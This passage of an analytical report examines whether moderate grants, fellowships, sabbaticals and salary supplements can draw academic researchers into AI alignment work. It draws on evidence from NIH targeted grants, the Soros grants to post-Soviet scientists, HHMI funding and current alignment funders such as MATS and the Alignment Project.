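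The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A 25% chance of $400,000 a year is worth $100,000 a year on average, so guaranteeing Hugo the same $400,000 would quadruple his expected funding. Myers did not test guaranteed offers, but his result suggests that inviting a few chosen professors to switch might work better than making them compete.

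Myers also checked whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists published. NIH panels score proposals by scientific field, but the institutes that fund them mostly specialise in diseases. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of funding because one institute has a tighter budget. Using these differences, he found that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A funder that wants scientists to stay with a new topic may have to keep funding them, or help them become well enough known in it to win other grants.

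Targeted calls may still be worth the extra expense, because Myers found signs that they attracted more productive scientists. In 2019 he knew of no grant meant simply to help a scientist change a laboratory's focus. Ordinary grants pay for research on the new topic, but the scientist first has to learn enough about it to write a convincing proposal. A small grant for that preparation might remove part of the cost Myers measured, though nobody in his data received one.

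### Five hundred dollars after the Soviet collapse

Much smaller grants had large effects in the former Soviet Union. Public money for science nearly disappeared after 1991, and Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that leading scientists took posts abroad and thousands of others left science. In December 1992, the financier George Soros announced a $100 million foundation to support the scientists who remained. Its first programme paid researchers $500 each.

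Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, so the foundation used simple eligibility rules instead of reviewing proposals. Applicants needed at least three papers published since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. They also had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, worked abroad for no more than three months that year, and promised to spend most of 1993 on their research. The money went out four months after the announcement.

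Ina Ganguli used the rule to compare scientists who had just enough papers with those who just missed. The comparison was fairer because the programme was introduced suddenly, so nobody could have written an extra paper years earlier in order to qualify. Ganguli (2017) reports that the programme reached over 28,000 scientists, whose individual grants would have cost about $14 million at $500 each. Among scientists near the cut-off, the grants more than doubled publications and made people significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted.

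Ganguli tracked scientists through the papers and addresses in a publication database, so someone who kept a laboratory job but stopped publishing would be hard to distinguish from someone who left science. This limitation affects the result on staying in science more than the result on publications.

The grants worked because the scientists were so poor. A 1993 household survey suggests that the average Russian wage was about $26 a month, and some scientists earned far less or went unpaid. Ganguli estimates that the $500 grant was roughly a year's salary for a scientist, and many recipients said they spent it on basic needs.

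In the simple model from the theory section, a physicist who earned $500 a year and could get $900 in a private business would need a θ of at least 0.59 to stay in science. The grant would raise her income for the year to $1,000, so she could stay even if she had no preference for research. A grant that doubled Ana's nine-month salary would pay her an extra $131,000 a year, but she would still earn $138,000 less than the company offers her.

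The results also varied with scientists' alternatives. Moscow had higher salaries, more alternative jobs and more sources of other funding. Outside Moscow, the individual grants did more to keep people in science. In Moscow, they seem to have reduced emigration instead, perhaps because moving abroad was a more realistic option there.

A second grant of $1,000 went to the research teams of the applicants whose best papers had appeared in the most influential journals. It led the team leaders to publish more but seems to have made emigration easier, probably because scientists who kept publishing remained attractive to foreign employers.

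### Long and flexible funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, gives leading biomedical scientists large, long-term grants, tolerates early failure and lets them change their plans. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific plans. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of HHMI investigators with those of NIH-funded scientists.

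The HHMI scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, which might be expected if they took more risks. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research, but HHMI let them choose the new direction. If a foundation gave AI professors similar freedom, some would probably try new subjects, but alignment might not be among them.

HHMI also selects scientists it expects to do exceptional work, so the comparison depends on finding equally promising NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil says the reported effect is so large that it may be too good to be true. It also expresses doubt that the model would work beyond HHMI's narrow elite, and cites Azoulay's own uncertainty about how well it would scale.

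HHMI grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than NIH grants, so the comparison can't show which of these features matters. To try to separate the effects of size and length, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors how a hypothetical, unexpected grant for any project would change their work, and randomly varied the grant's size and length.

Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Larger grants made people more likely to expand their existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose projects less related to their current work. Realistic changes of 15–30% in a grant's size or length changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

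A funder who wants to redirect scientists should therefore not expect a larger unrestricted grant to do so. Myers and Tham think that a grant's design has more effect on who applies than on what recipients do with the grant.

They also estimated how professors trade money against time, using the formula

value of a grant = α × size^γ × length^(1−γ).

γ (gamma) was about 0.8, so a 1% larger grant was worth nearly four times as much to professors as a 1% longer one. Across the grants in the survey, the average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year. For the median real grant at these universities, $300,000 over three years, the formula implies only about $21,000.

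### When federal money falls

Cuts to funding can also redirect academics. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked grant records from 22 US universities to patents, papers and career records between 2001 and 2017. It compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such cut.

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
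|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | +29% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Fell by about 80% of the average rate |

The lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential than average, while the extra patents tended to receive fewer citations. Companies often write contracts that give them rights to the results of research they sponsor. Of the patents owned by private companies, over 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

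Babina and colleagues argue that the researchers' objectives changed with their source of funding. A lack of resources alone would not explain why they patented more.

All the effects came from researchers who had not won a recent award when funding was cut. A professor with three years of funding left can ignore a bad year, while one whose grant is about to end may accept a sponsor's terms. For the same reason, an alignment grant might redirect more people if it went to professors whose other funding was about to run out, especially after cuts like those of 2025. However, Babina's team studied funding cuts, and new grants might not have the opposite effect.

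### What research money is worth in salary

Comparing a grant with a company's offer requires knowing how much researchers value research funding. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked US professors in all major fields how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding, and $68 for one hour less of administration.

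At that rate, the median professor would value $200,000 a year in research money about as much as a $20,000 raise. A foundation would have to give Ana about $2.7 million a year in research money to make up for the $269,000 difference between her nine-month salary and her $400,000 offer, so research grants are a poor way to compete on pay.

The figure of 10 cents on the dollar may not apply to such large sums, because a first research assistant is usually worth more to a professor than a tenth assistant. It is also a median, and professors' answers varied widely. In Bertolotti and colleagues' model, people who would pay more for research inputs believe they can do more with them. An AI professor who needs more computing power to run an important experiment might give up much more than 10 cents on the dollar.

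Relieving professors of administrative work looks cheaper than giving them more research funds. The median professor would value five fewer hours of it a week, over a 30-week academic year, at about $10,000. By the same estimates, it would take about $100,000 in research funds to make that professor equally happy. A university might provide the relief by paying for an administrator or a replacement teacher.

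These choices were hypothetical, so nobody took a pay cut. The answers come from the same survey as Myers and Tham's study. According to *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), only 4,388 of the 131,672 professors invited, or 3.3%, completed it. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) reports that respondents' universities received about as much research funding as other professors' universities. Myers and Tham also found that reported salaries matched public records well. These checks make a badly skewed sample less likely, but they cannot show whether professors who care more about research funding were more likely to answer a survey about it.

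### From biologists to AI researchers

Myers's dollar figures probably do not apply to AI. He notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost over $100,000. A machine learning professor can often study a new question with the same processors and much of the same code, so the equipment costs of switching topics should be lower. Learning a new literature and giving up a reputation in an old one may be just as hard as in biomedicine, and some alignment experiments require models that only companies have.

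The cost of redirecting a scientist should also differ with age and rank. A second-year PhD student has little expertise to give up and decades in which to benefit from a new subject. A tenured professor aged 60 has more expertise to give up and fewer years to benefit. However, in Myers and Tham's survey, only tenured professors became more willing to take risks when grants were longer. None of these studies estimated the cost of switching separately for each age group, so they don't show whether students or professors would be cheaper to redirect.

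The pay gap matters more for retention. NIH applicants were mostly choosing between grants, and the scientists whom Soros kept in research were choosing between poverty and modest jobs nearby. None of these studies covers a domestic employer that pays several times a scientist's salary for similar research, as frontier laboratories do. Some Soviet scientists could earn far more in the West, but they had to emigrate, whereas a Berkeley professor can join Anthropic without leaving the country.

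Successfully redirecting scientists could make them harder to retain. Companies hire alignment researchers, so a professor who uses a grant to become known for alignment work may get a job offer from one. Similarly, the Soviet team leaders kept their chance of a job abroad by continuing to publish.

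## Whether moderate grants can draw researchers into alignment

The studies of biomedical and Soviet grants can only suggest what alignment grants might do. Several funders now offer alignment grants, and their own web pages describe who applies, what the money pays for and, in some cases, where recipients later work.

### Current grants

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest based on public information, estimates that Coefficient gave the field about $400 million in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. These totals include policy work and training. For technical research, Coefficient made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make $130 million or more in 2025, according to *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy*.

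Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million in grants over five months. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, salaries or a new professor's laboratory. Applicants began with a 300-word outline and needed no background in safety. They could request start-up money for a faculty job while still considering industry jobs.

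Money may no longer be the main limit on grants. Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advertisement that only three people handled its technical grants, and that their time regularly limited what it could fund. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute as smaller grants, considers only researchers nominated by experts because it cannot assess more (FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*). Talented people whom nobody in the field knows therefore have little chance of being nominated.

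The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund that pays up to £1 million per project and welcomes people ["just beginning to explore"](*The Alignment Project*) the subject.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of all applications. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the money.

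Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered grants of up to $1 million and of $1–5 million in 2026, each for one to three years. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that academics are "underleveraged" because industry labs do most of the safety research on the largest models and have little commercial reason to fund basic safety science.

OpenAI tried something similar in December 2023, when it announced $10 million in Superalignment grants. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, even without alignment experience. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team five months after announcing the grants.

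### Fellowships and career grants

Fellowships pay people to spend a few months working on a project with an experienced mentor. MATS, a nonprofit programme in Berkeley and London, received 2,210 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. In autumn 2026, it offered fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing.

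Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays much more. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full time on safety.

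Coefficient Giving also pays for graduate study, career changes and a professor's one-year sabbatical. Its *Career development and transition funding* describes four recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree and now tests models for misalignment at the AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai planned to study technical AI safety but took a job in biosecurity. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, now works on technical governance, and Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to a PhD on law and AI. Only Souly works directly on alignment, and because the funder chose these examples, other recipients may have done less well.

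### What the pay figures imply

If a company pays 63% more than a university, the academic earns 39% less than the company researcher (1 ÷ 1.63 = 61%). For the top 1% of each sector in 2021, the same calculation gives 80% less. The table compares both gaps with Stern's 25% discount for the freedom to publish. The first column uses a hypothetical academic salary of $100,000.

| | 63% premium | Top 1% |
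|---|---|---|
| Academic pay | $100,000 | $392,000 |
| Company pay | $163,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Academic pay needed after a 25% discount | $122,000 | $1,455,000 |
| Shortfall | $22,000 | $1,063,000 |

Two months of summer pay would cover the first shortfall for a professor who didn't already receive it, but no ordinary research grant could cover the second.

The stated prices in Sauermann and Roach's survey varied too much for one discount to apply to everyone. Someone who didn't mind giving up publishing would need the full $63,000 in the first column unless they liked something else about the university. The same is true of an alignment researcher who could publish at a company.

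These calculations are only illustrative, because the 63% comes from people who changed jobs, Stern's discount comes from job offers, and the earnings records end in 2021.

### The cost of an added year of research

A funder can compare different uses of its money by estimating the cost of a researcher-year, meaning one person working full time on alignment for a year, that would not have happened otherwise:

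cost per added researcher-year = yearly cost ÷ (full-time researchers × share added).

The share added is the fraction of the work that exists only because of the grant. Nobody has measured it for alignment grants, so the shares in the table are guesses, as are most of the costs.

| Group | Yearly cost | Full-time researchers | Share added | Cost per added researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors who will stay | $200,000 | 1.33 | 40% | $375,000 |
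| PhD students choosing a problem | $80,000 | 1 | 50% | $160,000 |
| Professors with a laboratory offer | $129,000 | 0.5 | 30% | $860,000 |
| People outside the hiring centres | $90,000 | 1 | 70% | $129,000 |

A year of a student's work counts the same here as a year of a professor's, which favours the students.

The first row describes a three-year grant of $600,000 to a professor who, without it, would keep the same job and study something else. The professor spends a third of their time on the project and hires one student. If only 20% of the work were new, the cost per added year would double to $750,000.

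Myers's results suggest that most professors who switch will want to stay close to what they know, and the Alignment Project's awards fit that pattern. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, will apply their expertise in the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

A professor who moves into alignment can also supervise others. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a review by Weronika Żurek that found the field is short of senior mentors and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026 alone. If the review is right, another professor may help the field more than another student, even at twice the cost.

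A PhD student without a fellowship usually works as a research assistant on a project the adviser already has money for. A fellowship lets the student choose a first problem, provided the adviser agrees. Coefficient Giving considers supporting students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach, as well as those without enough money.

The $80,000 in the table covers a stipend, tuition and some computing. Some awards have cost less. In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers' degrees, or about $40,000 per person per year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has offered PhD fellowships in AI safety with a $40,000 annual stipend plus tuition. But a funder that picks students who already have an alignment project may add little alignment research. If only 10% of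 the funded work would not have happened otherwise, each added year of research would cost $800,000.

Suppose Ana, a professor who earns $131,000 a year, has a $400,000 offer from a laboratory. Stern's estimates implied a 35% pay discount for the most open research jobs. If Ana would accept that discount, she would turn down the offer for $260,000, so a funder would have to add $129,000 a year to her salary. University pay rules might not allow the supplement, and any equity in the laboratory's offer would make it harder to match.

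The 30% in the table assumes that, of ten such professors, three would have stayed without the extra pay, four would have joined a company's safety team, and three would have moved to capabilities research. Only the last three add alignment research by staying. Each spends half their time on it, since teaching and other duties take up the rest. A funder could do better by finding the people most likely to switch to capabilities, but those people are also likely to be the least interested in alignment.

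**Able people outside the main hiring centres.** A strong mathematician in Nairobi or Warsaw may be choosing between a modest academic salary and a local software job, with no realistic chance of a visa to work in San Francisco. The table assumes $50,000 for salary, $20,000 for computing and $20,000 for a mentor's time. The Soviet grants show that modest sums can have large effects where research pay is low, although the recipients kept working in their own fields.

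The Alignment Project's applications from 42 countries suggest wide interest, but they do not show how many applicants lacked better offers. Isolation may be a bigger obstacle than pay. One former MATS fellow described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Without a mentor and colleagues, a researcher on a moderate grant may produce very little.

### Would recipients have done the work anyway?

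Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' own opinions, and only two published the response rate for the survey behind their results.

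MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes do. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had answered. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS now says on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Neither the survey nor the website figure shows how many would have done so without the programme.

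In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that committed would probably have found their way into the field anyway. However, their answer is better evidence that they didn't need the stipend than that they didn't need the programme. Someone might come unpaid because they badly need a mentor, and 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. MATS had already cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour on the advice of former fellows, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

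Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster. That can be valuable even if they would all have entered eventually. For example, 100 fellows might cost $80,000 each, including mentors and housing, and 75 of them might later work in the field. If ten of those 75 would never have entered otherwise, and each stays for five years, the programme adds 50 researcher-years at $160,000 each. If all 75 would have entered anyway, but six months later, it adds 37.5 researcher-years at about $213,000 each. Neither figure includes the salaries that later employers pay.

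Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission, but that would be difficult with one MATS cohort. In summer 2026, about 600 applicants passed the scoring stage on the main research track. Mentors then ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. At most about 20% of those who passed therefore got an offer, and the share was probably lower among those who barely passed. Even if the fellowship raised a person's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, the difference at the scoring cut-off would be four points or less. With 200 people on each side, chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

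Rejected applicants can also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Other rejected applicants presumably joined rival programmes. A comparison that ignored this would make the fellowship look less useful than it is. Programmes could deal with the small numbers by combining their records, or by holding a lottery among applicants whom mentors rate equally.

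### Old projects under a new name

A professor who studies how to make image classifiers reliable could add a paragraph about misaligned AI to an existing proposal and run the same experiments. The funder would count this as a new alignment project, even though the professor's research topic hadn't changed.

Funders try to avoid paying for research that would happen anyway. Coefficient Giving may turn down applicants who could get equivalent money elsewhere. The AI Security Institute has a separate fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, for research that would not otherwise occur. But every applicant has a reason to say their work depends on the grant, and the funder can rarely check.

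Many projects are partly new. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to study a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop. They will test it at a larger scale, which they might have wanted to do anyway, and examine whether it can steer models towards aligned behaviour, a question more specific to alignment. A funder could ask applicants which experiments they would drop without the grant. It could also compare proposals with earlier papers, as Myers did, though marking proposals down for resembling earlier work would penalise professors who bring useful expertise from their old field.

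Relabelling an existing project as alignment wastes less money if the project was already useful. If a professor who works on robustness uses an alignment grant to hire a second student, the student's work may be new even though the professor's topic has not changed.

### When recipients join a laboratory

Anthropic's fellowship also works as a recruitment programme. Four months of stipend and computing cost about $127,000 per fellow, excluding benefits and mentors' time. If 35% of fellows join the company, it spends roughly $360,000 per recruit, about the minimum yearly salary it advertises for an alignment researcher. Anthropic pays for its own recruits, but a foundation that trains someone for a laboratory has to ask whether the move helps alignment research.

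The answer depends on what the person would have done without the grant.

| Without the grant | After the grant | Effect on alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Laboratory safety team | Large gain |
| Unrelated research | Laboratory safety team | Gain, unless an equally good person would have filled the post |
| Alignment at a university | Laboratory safety team | Gain or loss, depending on model access, independence and students |
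| Alignment at a university | Capabilities research | Loss |
| Capabilities research | Capabilities research | Small gain from work done during the grant |

A foundation can benefit when a laboratory starts paying a recipient's salary, because it can then fund someone else. The move is a greater loss when the recipient is one of the few professors who supervise alignment students, or studies harms that a company would rather not publicise. In the fourth row, the grant causes the loss only if it helped the person get the laboratory job.

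Few MATS alumni report working on capabilities. In the 2024 analysis, 1.4% of respondents did, or 4% after adding two people who replied late. People who left alignment may have been less willing to answer, so the true share could be higher. The boundary between safety and capabilities work is also becoming less clear at Anthropic, whose fellowship now has tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems as well as safety, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

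### Salaries, part-time posts and prizes

A funder could pay nonprofit institutes to offer higher salaries instead of making grants to universities. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects, has commonly offered new recipients about 70% of what it expected them to earn in industry, according to a discussion of the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. One commenter argued that academic pay would be the wrong standard because the fund cannot offer tenure or a professor's prestige.

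For someone who could earn $400,000, 70% is $280,000. If half of the people an institute hired at that salary would otherwise have done no alignment research, each added researcher-year would cost $560,000, not counting computing and office space. This is more than the estimate for a professor who stays at a university, but the institute gets an experienced researcher's full attention. An institute may be the better choice for a project that needs a team working together every day.

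Funding a sabbatical can free a professor to work on alignment full-time for less. Replacing Ana's salary for a year would cost about $131,000 plus benefits. If 60% of professors who took such a sabbatical would otherwise have done no alignment work that year, each added researcher-year would cost about $218,000. The sabbatical would also give them time to prepare for a new topic, the kind of help Myers could not find in 2019. Some would return to their old topic afterwards, so a funder might reserve money for those who wanted to continue.

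A part-time company appointment lets a professor keep tenure and students while gaining access to the company's models. One day a week at a full-time salary of $400,000 would pay $80,000, which might be enough to keep someone in academia who was nearly ready to leave. The company would usually control what the professor could publish from that work. A part-time post at the AI Security Institute might offer more independence, but at much lower pay.

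Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success, such as finding inputs that make a model break its rules. They pay only after the work is done, so they help people who already have time and computing power more than people who need to buy them. If 50 equally good teams compete for $500,000, each wins $10,000 on average, which would not justify spending $100,000 on experiments. But a funder does not need to know the entrants or trust their references, so a small competition could find able people whom a nomination system would miss. The funder could then offer the best of them a fellowship.
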